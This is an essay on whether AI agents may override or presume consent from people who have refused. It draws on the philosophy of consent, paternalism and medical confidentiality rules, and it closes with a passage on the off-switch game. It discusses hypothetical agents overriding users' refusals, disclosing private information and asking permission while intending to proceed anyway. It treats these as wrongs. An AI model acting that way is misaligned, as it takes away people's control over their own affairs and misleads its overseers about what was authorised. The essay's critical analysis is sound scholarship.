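# Should AI Agents Ever Act on Presumed Consent From People Who Have Refused?

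## What consent, refusal and presumed consent mean

Consent is a person's permission for someone else to do something that would otherwise wrong her, such as cut her hair, borrow her car or read her medical file. Presumed consent means treating a person as consenting because she probably would, although she has not said so. In organ donation, for example, some countries let surgeons take organs from dead people who did not register an objection while alive. The problem is harder when a person has said no and an AI agent, a program that can send messages, spend money and change files on someone's behalf, calculates that going ahead anyway would be good for her.

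### What consent does

People have rights over their bodies, property and private information, and each right gives everyone else a duty not to interfere. Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, describes consent as cancelling one of these duties. If a woman lets a friend practise hairdressing on her, she releases the friend from the duty not to touch her hair, so the friend does not wrong her by cutting it. If she had not consented, she would have a complaint that nobody else has, even if the haircut turned out well.

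The act may still be wrong for other reasons. Healey imagines the owner of a great painting who consents to its destruction. Burning it would not wrong the owner, but people may have a general duty not to destroy great art, which the owner cannot cancel. Consent also doesn't always cancel every duty to the person who gives it. If a patient agrees to either of two operations and the surgeon picks the one she believes is much worse for him, she still wrongs him, because her duty of care is separate from her duty not to operate on him without permission.

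A person doesn't need a good reason to consent. *The Scope of Consent*, a paper on what a permission covers, calls the power to consent "radically discretionary", meaning that a person may use it for good reasons, for bad ones, on a whim or to impress her boss. She must also be free to refuse without a good reason, because otherwise she would only have the power to say yes.

Philosophers disagree about what consent requires. On the mental-state view, a person consents once she inwardly waives her right. On the behavioural view, she must also communicate this, or at least try to. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the case of a father who sees through a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from the father's car. The father cannot reach him, and inwardly lets him have the money so that the son will not be a thief. Renzo thinks the father has consented,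 but admits that many readers will disagree.

The dispute over what consent is affects whether anyone can presume it. If consent is a state of mind, an outsider can estimate whether someone consents, much as one guesses that a friend is hungry. *Can consent be presumed?* (2011) takes the opposite view, that consent is a public act of authorisation. On that view, evidence that a person would have liked the result is not evidence that she authorised it. Renzo adds that the person who acts also needs to know what is permissible, or he risks doing wrong by accident. Whichever view is right, an AI agent that works from messages and records has only outward signs to go on.

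### What a refusal does

In *Normative Consent Is Not Consent*, Manson divides a change of permission into a starting position, an act and an end position. At the start, one person may not do a certain thing unless another consents. The other person's consent lifts this prohibition, and her refusal leaves it in place.

So a refusal usually changes very little in the permissions themselves. What it changes is how much anyone can doubt. Before it, a neighbour could honestly wonder whether she would mind. An express refusal, meaning a "no" in words or in writing about an act or a kind of act, settles that. (Under an opt-out system, where silence counts as permission, a refusal does more work, because it is the only thing standing in the way.)

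Dougherty argues in *Fickle Consent* that a person's present dissent, if "well-formed", prevails over any consent she gave earlier or may give later, binding contracts aside. In his example, Alfred has long wanted an earring and has arranged for a friend to pierce his ear, but he calls it off that morning. The friend knows that Alfred always loses his nerve at this point and always regrets it, and that he will later say the piercing would have been fine. It would still be wrong to pierce the ear. Dougherty defends the principle as a rule that serves people's interests when everybody follows it, and he doubts that it can be explained by some feature of each individual case.

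### Kinds of consent

Implied consent is consent shown by conduct. The old example of an arm held out for an injection comes from *O'Brien v. Cunard S.S. Co*, decided by the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts in 1891. Mary O'Brien was sailing from Queenstown to Boston, where the port detained immigrants who could not show protection against smallpox. She stood among about 200 women while the ship's surgeon examined arms and vaccinated those without a mark. She told him she had been vaccinated before and it had left no mark. He said he would vaccinate her again, and she held up her arm. She later sued for assault and lost. The court held that the surgeon could go only by her outward behaviour, "whatever her unexpressed feelings may have been".

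Implied consent is a form of actual consent because it rests on something the person did, as it did in O'Brien's case. Whether silence counts as consent is more doubtful. A. John Simmons, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), allows that it can when a person faces a clear choice and no coercion, as when the chair of a meeting asks for objections and nobody speaks. *Consent ain't anything* (2016) goes further and treats the absence of dissent as sufficient whenever the person had real access to dissent. European data protection law is stricter. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) explain in *Can AI be Consentful?* that consent to the use of personal data requires "a clear affirmative act", though the law also recognises grounds for using data other than consent. None of these positions supports presuming consent from someone who has refused.

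Consent is presumed when the person has done nothing to give or refuse it. For example, a man takes a pen from an absent friend's desk because he is sure she would not mind. Dougherty uses a similar example but thinks that friends may not need consent for such small things, which would justify taking the pen without presuming consent.

Hypothetical consent is the consent a person would give under stated conditions. For example, someone might pull up a plant in his neighbour's garden because he recognises it as poisonous to her dog and thinks she would agree if she knew. Simmons separates three versions. Ideal consent is what a fully rational person would agree to, counterfactual consent is what a real person could or would have agreed to if pressed, and dispositional consent is what a real person would have agreed to had she been able. He accepts only the dispositional version as a genuine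 appeal to consent, as in the treatment of an unconscious accident victim. On his account, the other two are arguments that the arrangement is a good one, and mentioning consent makes them no stronger or weaker. "She would agree if she were thinking rationally" is also an argument of this kind, although it sounds like a claim about her.

Surrogate consent comes from someone who decides for a person who cannot, as when a parent agrees to a child's dental filling. A surrogate for an adult may try to choose what the person would have chosen (substituted judgment) or what is best for her (the best interests standard). Either way, having a good idea of what she wants does not by itself give someone the authority to decide for her.

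Approval can also come after the fact. A man comes home to find that his flatmate has opened his parcel and put the frozen food away, and says he is glad. People sometimes call this retrospective consent, though "retrospective endorsement" avoids assuming that the approval is consent. Dougherty reports that philosophers are divided on whether it can be. In favour of the idea, parents often try to treat children in ways the children will accept as adults, and approval given afterwards looks much like approval given beforehand. Dougherty remains suspicious of it. A practical difficulty is that the endorsement does not yet exist when the person acts, so they can only predict it.

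### Whose refusal an agent can meet

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that plan, coordinate and carry out complex tasks with reduced human oversight. For example, an agent with access to a user's email account can send a message that a chatbot would only draft.

An agent acts for its principals, the people or organisations whose instructions it follows. *Claude's new constitution* names three for Anthropic's Claude models: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly lists OpenAI, developers and users, and gives each instruction an authority level so that a model can resolve conflicts between instructions. Any of these parties can refuse something. A user may tell her agent not to write to her landlord, and a shop that deploys a customer service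 agent may forbid refunds above a certain sum.

An affected third party is someone other than the agent's principal whose person, property or data the agent's act affects, such as a colleague who has asked people to leave her shared folder alone. The user cannot lift that prohibition, because the colleague made it. Manson gives the example of someone who "permits" a stranger to take another person's car. He argues that this permission has no role to play at all, so it is not even a faulty consent. The agent's authorization scope, the set of acts its principal has permitted, therefore cannot by itself determine what the agent may do to other people.

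Philosophers of consent write about duties between persons, and perhaps software cannot owe anyone a duty. In that case, the duty rests with the people behind the software. Jenkins and colleagues point out that these people can be hard to identify, since a single agent may combine a base model, plug-ins, stored memory and sub-agents from different makers.

Suppose a woman tells her assistant agent not to tell her brother that she is ill, then answers no calls or messages for two days. The agent judges that telling him would help her. She is the principal and the refusal is hers, so her brother's wish to know, however strong, cannot release the agent from her instruction. Her illness is also hers to disclose. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, lists private information, bodies and property among the things that consent governs.

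### Filling a silence, explaining a refusal away, overriding it

An agent that lacks consent might try to justify going ahead in three ways. It can presume consent where the person has said nothing, argue that a refusal doesn't count, or override the refusal.

Presuming consent, in the strict sense, means acting on a guess about what a person wants when she has said nothing on the matter. *Can consent be presumed?* describes a presumption as proceeding as if something were true when no compelling evidence shows that it is, unless there is sufficient evidence that it is false. An express refusal is evidence that consent is absent, and normally the best evidence anyone could have, so the presumption no longer holds once the person has said no.

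*Confidentiality*, guidance from the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, covers a case close to the woman's. If a patient lacks the capacity to decide, a doctor may reasonably assume that the patient would want those closest to her to know her general condition and prognosis, unless she indicates otherwise or has done so before. Capacity means the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. If the woman had never mentioned her brother, an agent might use similar reasoning, though not answering her phone does not show that she lacks capacity. Her two days of silence leave many other questions open, but she had already answered the question of whether to tell her brother.

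To explain a refusal away is to claim that it does not count or does not cover this act. The claim might be that she misunderstood, that someone pressured her, that she lacked capacity, or that she meant something else, such as "let me tell him myself at the weekend" when she said "don't tell my brother". Such readings are sometimes correct, and an agent that took every refusal literally would serve people badly. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up her desktop and loses all the files on it. Its remedy is for the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask when appropriate. The woman is not answering, so the agent cannot check its reading just when it is most tempted to choose a convenient one.

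People can take a similar shortcut when judging capacity, from "she refused something that would help her" to "she cannot be thinking clearly". The GMC forbids doctors to reason this way. They must presume that an adult patient has capacity, and may not infer the lack of it from a decision they disagree with. Some cases are still hard. Dougherty discusses a variant of the Odysseus story by the philosopher Andy Egan, in which the sirens' song leaves its hearers sane and calm but changes what they want. Odysseus has asked his sailors to keep him tied to the mast, and now he rationally asks them to let him go. Dougherty thinks the sailors are kidnapping him if they refuse. When he put the case to a conference audience, they voted 27 to 10 the other way. A show of hands proves little, but it suggests that careful people can disagree about which refusals count.

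Even if the agent has good evidence that a refusal was defective, it still has no consent. Manson observes that an invalid refusal ordinarily leaves things as they were. If someone coerces a man into refusing to sign a contract, the man has not thereby signed it. Discounting the refusal leaves the agent as if the person had said nothing, so it still needs grounds to presume consent or some other reason to act without it. The GMC's rules keep these steps separate. When a patient who seems to lack capacity asks a doctor to keep her condition private, the doctor should first try to persuade her to let an appropriate person know. If she still objects, the doctor may disclose relevant information where this would be of overall benefit to her, provided the doctor tells her first and records the reasons. The disclosure is justified by her benefit, so the doctor does not need to presume that she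 consented.

The political philosopher David Estlund argues that an invalid refusal can sometimes work like consent. In his example, a flight attendant tells the uninjured passengers to help her save the others after a plane crash, and one refuses to follow her orders. Estlund holds that the refusal is void because it is wrong, and that the passenger has the same obligation as if he had agreed. Manson replies that the passenger must then have had the obligation from the start, so it does not depend on consent. Where consent is necessary, it is still missing if someone ought to give it but does not. For example, it may be wrong for a person to deny a poor neighbour things she hardly uses, but the neighbour is still not entitled to take them.

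The remaining course is to override the refusal, which means admitting that it stands and acting against it for a reason other than consent. Dougherty accepts that a man running from a violent mob may cross a lawn whose owner has told him to keep off. The man makes no claim about what the owner secretly wants. Similarly, doctors in the UK may in exceptional cases disclose information against a patient's refusal if keeping quiet would expose other people to a risk of death or serious harm. The GMC's examples include a patient who is unfit to drive. The doctor must weigh the harm that disclosure could do to the patient and to public trust in the profession, and must consider whether a smaller intrusion would be enough.

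That rule concerns danger to others. When a patient with capacity refuses to let a particular person know, and sharing the information would only benefit her own care, the doctor may encourage her to reconsider but must otherwise abide by her wishes. The agent's reason, that telling the brother would help her, is of this weaker kind. It would have a stronger case if it had signs that she was lying injured at home, but it would then have to say openly that it was acting against her instruction because of the danger. Other people could examine that claim by asking what the signs were and why the agent did not call an ambulance, which she had never forbidden. If the agent recorded the same act as "presumed consent", its log would wrongly indicate that she had agreed to her brother being told.

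## Philosophical arguments: can the consent a person would give replace the consent she refused?

People who act against a refusal often say that the other person would have agreed if she had known more, felt calmer or thought about it longer. Philosophers call this an appeal to hypothetical consent, and they have argued for about fifty years over whether such consent can make an action permissible. They mostly had patients and citizens in mind, but their arguments apply just as well to someone who has told an AI agent not to do something.

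### A hypothetical agreement binds no one

The best-known objection comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position*, a 1973 critique of John Rawls. Rawls had argued that people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own talents, tastes or ambitions would choose his. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", and asked why the imagined choice should matter to anyone who never made it. An actual contract is in itself a reason to enforce its terms, so a court may hold someone to a bad bargain because she signed it.

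Dworkin gives the example of two poker players who discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One proposes throwing the hand in. The other refuses because he knows he is about to win. He would certainly have agreed to such a rule before the game, but he never did. Dworkin thinks the first player's real argument is that throwing the hand in is fair, and if the second player could answer that argument, he would have nothing else to answer.

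Dworkin also imagines a man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned on Tuesday that it was valuable. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday does not entitle anyone to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Anyone who predicts consent has to choose what to assume about the person's knowledge and circumstances, and with enough freedom in that choice could find assumptions under which almost anybody would agree to almost anything.

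He allows an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding. Having every reason to think the man would consent to a transfusion helps to justify giving him one, even if he later converts to a religion that forbids it. The man's will was inclined towards the treatment at the time, so he loses nothing by not being asked. The exception doesn't cover a person who has refused, because her will was inclined the other way and she said so, whether or not anyone asked her.

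### What Enoch saves of hypothetical consent

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, thinks Dworkin's objection is right about some cases and wrong about others. He starts with three cases in which people naturally talk about what someone would have agreed to. In the first, doctors give blood to an unconscious patient. In the second, a state claims authority over citizens who never accepted it but would have if they were rational. In the third, a bystander holds back a walker who is about to step onto an unstable bridge. The walker is plainly unwilling, but the two share no language and an interpreter is still on the way.

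Enoch then states two general suspicions about such talk. One is that consent is a power, and a power has its effect only when someone uses it. A thirsty person gets no relief from the fact that there would have been water under other conditions. The other suspicion is that hypothetical consent does no work. Enoch sets this out as what he calls the Transitivity Argument, which goes roughly as follows:

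1. The act is permissible because the person would consent to it under certain conditions.
2. She would consent under those conditions because of certain reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the act is permissible because of those reasons.
5. So the hypothetical consent does nothing to justify the act.

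Enoch accepts everything up to the fourth line but denies that the fifth follows. He compares hypothetical consent to solubility. A substance dissolves in water because of its physical structure, but several different structures would make it dissolve, and a biologist may need to know only that it does. Similarly, a patient might agree to a transfusion because she fears death, loves her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion would be permissible in all these cases, then what matters is that she would agree, whatever her reason. This reply is weaker when the claim is that she would agree if she were rational, because, as Simmons argued, such a claim is really about whether the arrangement is good.

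To answer the complaint about missing water, Enoch proposes asking why actual consent matters in a given case, and then whether hypothetical consent could serve the same purpose. He applies this test to five patients. Two are conscious and refuse a blood transfusion, one because she is a Christian Scientist and the other because he is anxious about needles. Two more are unconscious and would have refused, one for each of these reasons. The fifth is unconscious and would happily have agreed. Enoch thinks doctors may transfuse the fifth patient and the unconscious man who fears needles. He is unsure about the other three, but he is confident that it is worse to transfuse the Christian Scientist than the anxious man, whether they are conscious or not.

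Both of these two people would refuse if they were conscious, so that can't explain the difference between their cases. We can also suppose that both would consent if they were rational, so that can't explain it either. Enoch also rules out their later feelings, because the difference would remain even if the Christian Scientist were perfectly happy afterwards.

Enoch himself attributes the difference to the depth of the commitment. He borrows from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt the idea of a higher-order desire, a desire about one's own desires. The anxious man wants to avoid the needle but may also wish he weren't afraid of it. The Christian Scientist wants to refuse blood and also wants to be a person who refuses it. Forcing blood on her is therefore an assault on her self in a way that forcing it on him is not. Enoch calls this concern non-alienation, which roughly means that a person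 should be able to live by her own deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can serve this aim, because asking what someone would accept if she were calm and informed helps to separate her commitments from her passing fears.

But people also care about having the final say, which Enoch calls sovereignty. He imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt at dinner. He tells her that he understands the risk and wants the salt. Bland food wouldn't stop him from living by his deep commitments, but if she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, because what he puts on his dinner is his decision. Once he has decided, it doesn't matter what he would have decided under other conditions.

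Enoch's defence of hypothetical consent gives very little support to someone who wants to act against an actual refusal. It may show that the person's refusal came from a fear she doesn't identify with, and that overriding the refusal would be less bad for that reason, but it can't show that she gave permission. Enoch illustrates the limit with a composer who seems to have made a mistake in a score. An editor who corrects it may be respecting her final say, since the correction is probably what she meant. If she insists that the note is right, the editor might still change it out of loyalty to her deeper musical aims, but could not plausibly claim to be respecting her say. Similarly, an AI agent that corrects a typing error in an instruction may be respecting the user's say, but it could not plausibly claim this if it overrode an instruction she had repeated.

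How much sovereignty matters depends on the kind of decision. Enoch thinks that when someone has refused sex, no claim about what they would have accepted under other conditions could ever make it permissible. He says almost the same of politics, where a dictatorship that happened to suit everyone's deep commitments would still be a dictatorship. He is less certain about blood transfusions, because the reason for giving one despite a refusal is powerful and concerns the patient's own good.

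Enoch writes that if the conscious man who fears needles suddenly passes out, the main problem in treating him has been solved. This is hard to accept, because the man refused this very needle a minute earlier. If fainting cancelled his refusal, a doctor could simply wait for him to faint, and an agent could wait for its user to fall asleep. More plausibly, his last decision stands until he makes another, at least if it concerned the same act and nothing important has changed. Enoch's judgment is easier to accept for an unconscious patient who never said anything.

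It is also unclear who should judge how deep a refusal goes. In a footnote, Enoch concedes that perhaps the state should not be diagnosing its citizens' deep commitments, and he leaves such political problems aside. A company would face the same problem if its agent sorted millions of users' refusals into deep and shallow ones. The woman from the previous section told her assistant agent not to tell her brother that she is ill. Her old messages might show that she hates keeping secrets from him, which would be some evidence about how she sees her own reluctance and a good reason to ask her again.

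Asking would still be necessary even if a prediction of her answer were accurate. Enoch mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend a book to anyone who asked but would resent someone who borrowed it without asking.

### Can a wrongful refusal be void?

Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, makes a bolder proposal, which he calls normative consent. He starts from an imbalance. Philosophers agree that consent is sometimes null, meaning that it has no moral effect, but they let a refusal take effect however bad the reasons for it. His argument can be put in six steps:

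1. Consent is sometimes null, and the moral situation is then as if the person had refused.
2. Some consent is null even though it expresses exactly what the person wants. For example, most people think nobody can make himself a slave by sincerely agreeing to it.
3. There is no good reason to exempt refusals from conditions of this kind.
4. So a refusal that it was wrong to give is sometimes null, and the moral situation is then as if the person had consented.
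5. A person who consents to someone's authority has a duty to obey her.
6. So a person who wrongly refuses to accept an authority may have a duty to obey it anyway.

This is why Estlund thinks the airline passenger who rejects the flight attendant's orders after a crash still has to follow them. He defines authority as the moral power to require an action by commanding it, and he ultimately hopes to explain the authority of states. Other writers have extended the idea to organ donation.

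Estlund does not think that every wrongful refusal is null. Suppose a man has borrowed a friend's car several times, and now refuses to lend the friend his own car for a trip to the cinema, although he isn't using it. The refusal is wrong, but the friend still may not take the car. A refusal of sex also keeps its force, even in a marriage where one partner refuses so often that it breaks a promise. But if someone never lets his roommate play the stereo, Estlund thinks his refusals stop counting after a certain point. He admits that he doesn't know the general rule, but he notes that in the car and sex cases, treating the refusal as null would let one person interfere with another's body or property. Treating a refusal of authority as null would only give the person who refused a duty, without permitting anyone to do anything.

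These limits exclude most of what an AI agent might do after a refusal. An agent that spends someone's money or changes her files interferes with her property, and telling her brother about her illness is an intrusion of much the same kind. A more basic obstacle is that Estlund's theory applies to refusals that are wrong, and a refusal that is merely bad for the person who makes it usually isn't wrong. Someone who turns down a pension scheme may be foolish, but she breaks no duty to the person who offered it. (A philosopher who believes in duties to oneself might disagree.)

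Estlund also holds that it makes no difference whether anyone asked for consent. He argues that if a woman would be under an authority whichever answer she gave, asking her would offer only a trivial choice. He may be right about authority, but not asking would be a dangerous habit elsewhere, because asking is how people usually find out that someone has a good reason to refuse.

The weakest step in the argument is the move from "her refusal is null" to "it is as if she had consented". In *The Nullity of Non-Consent Revisited*, Hagemeier (2022) challenges it with two cases in which a man agrees to join a gang run by a mobster called Tony. In the first, he agrees because Tony is holding a gun to his head. It makes sense to treat him as having refused, since he would have refused without the gun. In the second, he truly wants to be a mobster. His consent has no moral force, but it would be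 odd to treat him as having refused when he wanted to join. By the same reasoning, a wrongful refusal has no force either, but it does not become consent. Hagemeier, building on a suggestion by the philosopher Thomas Christiano, concludes that the practical effect of a null refusal is that other people may keep asking, which they may not do after a valid one.

This objection seems right. It also fits Manson's point that discounting a refusal leaves everything where it was before.

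Hagemeier also raises the bypass objection, which is closely related to the Transitivity Argument. Refusing the flight attendant is wrong because people are hurt, she has training and the passenger can help. Perhaps these facts give her authority directly, and the consent he ought to have given is unnecessary. Estlund had tried to answer this in advance. A person who believes that nobody has authority over him yet can still ask whether it would be wrong to refuse to accept someone's authority. In Estlund's view, the facts create a duty to consent and that duty creates the authority, but the facts would not be enough without the duty.

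Hagemeier replies that each link in this chain is a moral justification, so the chain has no obvious break. Enoch mentioned a possible break in medical cases, where a patient's reasons might cause her to consent without justifying anything, but Estlund can't appeal to it. Hagemeier also denies that the missing consent is even a partial ground for the result. If it were, removing it and keeping everything else would make the result disappear. Estlund's own remark about the trivial choice suggests that the result would remain.

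That last test has limited force. On Estlund's theory, the facts about the crash guarantee that refusing is wrong, so we can't remove the duty to consent without changing those facts. A substance's physical structure guarantees its solubility in the same way, and solubility still explains things. But even if Estlund's theory survives the bypass objection, it provides only duties to obey, and only for people who were wrong to refuse.

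### Mill's bridge and two kinds of paternalism

Someone who acts against a refusal for the refuser's own good may not need to mention consent. She can try to defend the act as paternalism, which means interfering with a person for that person's benefit. John Stuart Mill opposed paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859) but accepted interference in one famous case, on which Enoch based his walker. A man is about to cross a bridge that others know to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill allows anyone to "seize him and turn him back", as a reviewer recalls in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". Mill relies on what the man wants and makes no claim about what he would agree to. The man also wants to reach the other side, but the bridge would have kept him from doing so anyway.

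Philosophers distinguish soft paternalism from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism is interference with someone whose choice suffers from ignorance or incapacity, and hard paternalism is interference with a competent adult who knows what he is doing. In an example from the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2014), a soft paternalist might force a motorcycle helmet on a rider who doesn't know the risks, while a hard paternalist would also force one on a rider who knows them and prefers to go without. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, describes Fatima, a music lover whose doctors have told her that she may go deaf within a year unless she wears earplugs at concerts. She ignores the warning. If she understood it, a friend who hid her keys on the night of a concert would be a hard paternalist.

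The philosopher Joel Feinberg turned this distinction into a principle about criminal law. As *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains, he held that preventing people from harming themselves is never a good reason to prohibit conduct if their choice is voluntary enough. If the choice is less than substantially voluntary, preventing the harm is always a good reason, though other reasons may outweigh it.

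A great deal then depends on what counts as voluntary enough. Under a strict standard, almost any decision that a person makes in a hurry, in a bad mood or without all the facts would fail, and soft paternalism would permit nearly everything that hard paternalism does. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus paternalism*, criticised attempts to justify paternalism with a strict standard. He defended a person's right to make her own voluntary choices and take responsibility for the results, even where interference would leave her with more options later. (He has since come round to defending hard paternalism.)

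A further difficulty is what to do when a person's ignorance is his own fault. Suppose the man at the bridge has walked past three warning signs without reading them. If ignorance always justifies stopping someone, people who don't read things carefully lose control over much of their lives, but if ignorance that is a person's own fault never justifies it, the bystander must let him fall. Jason Hanna, whose book the *Notre Dame* reviewer discusses, argues that the line between soft and hard paternalism is too doubtful to support the usual case against paternalism.

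Mill's bridge example in *On Liberty* is a good test for an agent because the permission it gives is so narrow. A bystander may hold back a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe if there is no time to warn him, and needs to hold him only until someone can explain. If harm is a risk and not a certainty, Mill says one should warn the person and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too absorbed to think. An agent can usually send a warning in seconds, although the person may not read it in time. The harm it predicts is also likely to be only a risk. And some refusals involve no mistake to correct, as when a woman who is keeping her illness from her brother knows that she is ill and that he doesn't know.

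### Why an ill-informed refusal still counts

Doctors don't extend Mill's reasoning very far. A misunderstanding may invalidate a patient's consent to an operation, but if she refuses because of one, doctors usually still don't operate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes an adult with full capacity who refuses a safe operation that would prevent a moderate disability. The refusal rests on a simple mistake about the medical facts, and there is no time to correct it. Current practice still forbids strapping the patient to the bed and operating.

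The simplest explanation builds on Manson's account, in which a refusal only leaves an existing prohibition in place. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* uses Dougherty's phrase "perimeter of rights" for this protection, which surrounds a person by default until she opens it at a particular point. She can open it badly, for example under pressure or in ignorance, but she doesn't have to do anything well to leave it closed. Similarly, a cheque with a forged signature is worthless, but so is an unsigned one, however silly the reason for not signing it. The legal scholar Alasdair Maclean makes a similar argument about medical law, that if doctors may lawfully treat a competent adult only with consent, the right to refuse follows directly.

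This explains why the mistaken patient has given no permission. It doesn't fully explain why doctors may not act without permission, since the bystander at the bridge has none either. Enoch's idea of sovereignty helps, because having the final say over one's body includes being able to decide badly. The Stanford entry points out a problem with this answer. If a person stays sovereign even when she is uninformed or incapacitated, then the value of well-informed, self-directed choice can't determine which matters are hers to decide. Something else has to explain why she has the final say over her body but not over a place on an organ waiting list.

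There are also practical reasons to respect mistaken refusals. Doctors can often ask again after a mistaken refusal, but they can't undo a forced operation. An exception for mistaken refusals would be very easy to abuse, because experts who are sure of their advice tend to think that anyone who rejects it has misunderstood something.

Critics of the asymmetry can point to patients who refuse because they are mistaken. Suppose a patient wants above all to keep the use of her legs, and refuses an operation because she wrongly believes it would paralyse her. A doctor who honours her refusal defeats that aim, and she finds out too late. According to the Stanford entry, the philosopher Julian Savulescu has defended forced care in somewhat similar cases, because it would override a "mere desire", not a rational one. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* describes the common view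 that respect for autonomy does not require honouring desires based on too little understanding. If that is right, an ill-informed refusal seems to deserve no more respect than an ill-informed consent.

*Refusals and Requests* raises a related charge of inconsistency. Doctors are supposed to accept a patient's informed refusal even when it will harm her, but to reject an informed request for something that will harm her. Autonomy seems to outweigh well-being in the first case but not in the second. The obvious reply is that a patient who refuses is only asking the doctor not to intervene, while a patient who makes a request is asking the doctor to act, and doctors have a say over their own actions.

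The critics are right that the mistaken patient suffers a serious loss, and that having had her refusal respected is little consolation. But their case is strong only when the mistake is simple and plainly factual, and she would drop her refusal at once if she learned of it. Few refusals are like that, because a patient who misjudges a risk may also dislike hospitals, distrust the surgeon and want to be at home for her daughter's wedding. Nobody can say with confidence what she would decide if one of her beliefs changed.

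In many countries the law has a different asymmetry for adolescents, who may consent to treatment but can't always refuse it. The philosopher John Harris called it "palpable nonsense" to suppose that someone could be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Manson defended the rule by comparing it to a joint bank account, from which either spouse can make a payment that the other cannot veto. Lawlor (2016), in *Ambiguities and Asymmetries in Consent and Refusal*, replies that two spouses making separate purchases are not like one patient deciding about one treatment. In his example, a mother tells her daughter Lisa that she can choose whether to pay her rent, but intends to pay it from their joint account if Lisa doesn't, so Lisa has no choice. Lawlor grants that the mother's conduct might be justified, but she has deceived her daughter. An agent that asked "Shall I go ahead?"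 and went ahead whatever the answer would deceive its user in the same way.

### When the benefit is large

Consequentialists have the most direct argument for acting against a refusal, because they judge acts by their results. They treat a refusal as important evidence about what is good for a person, since people usually know their own lives best, but other evidence can outweigh it. The Stanford entry argues that patients often know less medicine than their doctors, and that sometimes a patient's family and friends all think a treatment is best for her, as she did herself before she changed her mind. It adds that a permanent disability will usually damage her life more than having one decision made for her. It also foresees algorithms and language models that reliably predict which patients will be glad to have undergone what they are now refusing.

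Some defenders of paternalism add that people reason badly in predictable ways, and that letting someone ruin her life through an error shows her little respect. Their case is most convincing when the benefit is great and permanent, the intrusion is brief, the prediction is reliable and no gentler method is available. An opponent then has to explain why letting a woman lose the use of her legs would be better than holding her arm still for a minute.

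One reply is that even if only results matter, they include the effect on everyone else. Suppose an agent overrides a hundred refusals and is right about the benefit in ninety-five. A consequentialist can point to the ninety-five who gained, although the other five suffered something they had expressly forbidden. But once people know that the agent will respect their "no" only when it agrees, they will tell it less and allow it to do less, and so lose help they would have welcomed. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* sets out the medical form of this argument, in which forced treatment makes the public less willing to follow medical advice, take part in research or fill in donor cards.

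However, overriding a refusal damages trust only if people find out. By this reasoning, a doctor thinking of medicating a patient without consent ought to consider whether the drug would leave traces, which seems corrupt. A consequentialist can answer that people will fully trust only a doctor who never makes such calculations. This answer is stronger for software than for doctors. A doctor might break a rule once and keep it secret for life, but a developer whose agent overrides refusals whenever the expected benefit is high enough has adopted a policy for every user and is unlikely to keep it hidden.

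Still, loss of public trust doesn't explain why the patient herself has a complaint. Some Jehovah's Witnesses believe they must refuse blood but don't believe that a forced transfusion would damn them or destroy their integrity. Forcing a transfusion on such a patient might save her life without ruining it, but it would still wrong her. On a view like Enoch's, it would wrong her because the decision was hers. If a large enough benefit always entitled someone else to decide, she would have the final say only when little was at stake.

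A refusal may still be outweighed. Enoch thinks there are reasons to save the conscious Christian Scientist's life as well as reasons to respect her refusal, and that which are weightier may vary with the context. Danger to other people is a separate matter, as in the GMC's rules, because she cannot waive their claims. If only she stands to lose, she was entitled to weigh the benefit and turn it down, and pointing to its size gives her no new information unless she had underestimated it.

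## Mathematical models of a machine that is told no

Computer scientists have built mathematical models that treat a refusal as consequentialists do, as one piece of evidence, which other evidence can outweigh. They mainly wanted to find out when a machine would let people switch it off, but the models also show how confident a machine would have to be before it acted against someone's "no", and what happens if it is too confident.

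### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with a plan that would be worth some amount, U, to a human. U is positive if the plan would be good for her and negative if it would be bad. The robot's sole aim is to do what is best for her, but only she knows U. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell her the plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) notes that the model fits any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a human. The "off switch" could be an instruction not to send a message.

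Suppose the human is rational, which here means that she allows the plan if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting then gives her U when the plan is good and 0 when it is bad, or max(U, 0) for short. The robot has to average over all the values of U that it considers possible. If E stands for this average, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without waiting, the best the robot can do is to carry out the plan if its average value is positive and switch itself off otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The value of deferring to her is the difference:

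Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This can never be negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. The average of max(U, 0) is therefore at least as large as both E[U] and 0, which are the only two values the robot could get without waiting.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob estimates that the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount from −40 to 60 to her, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that she says yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

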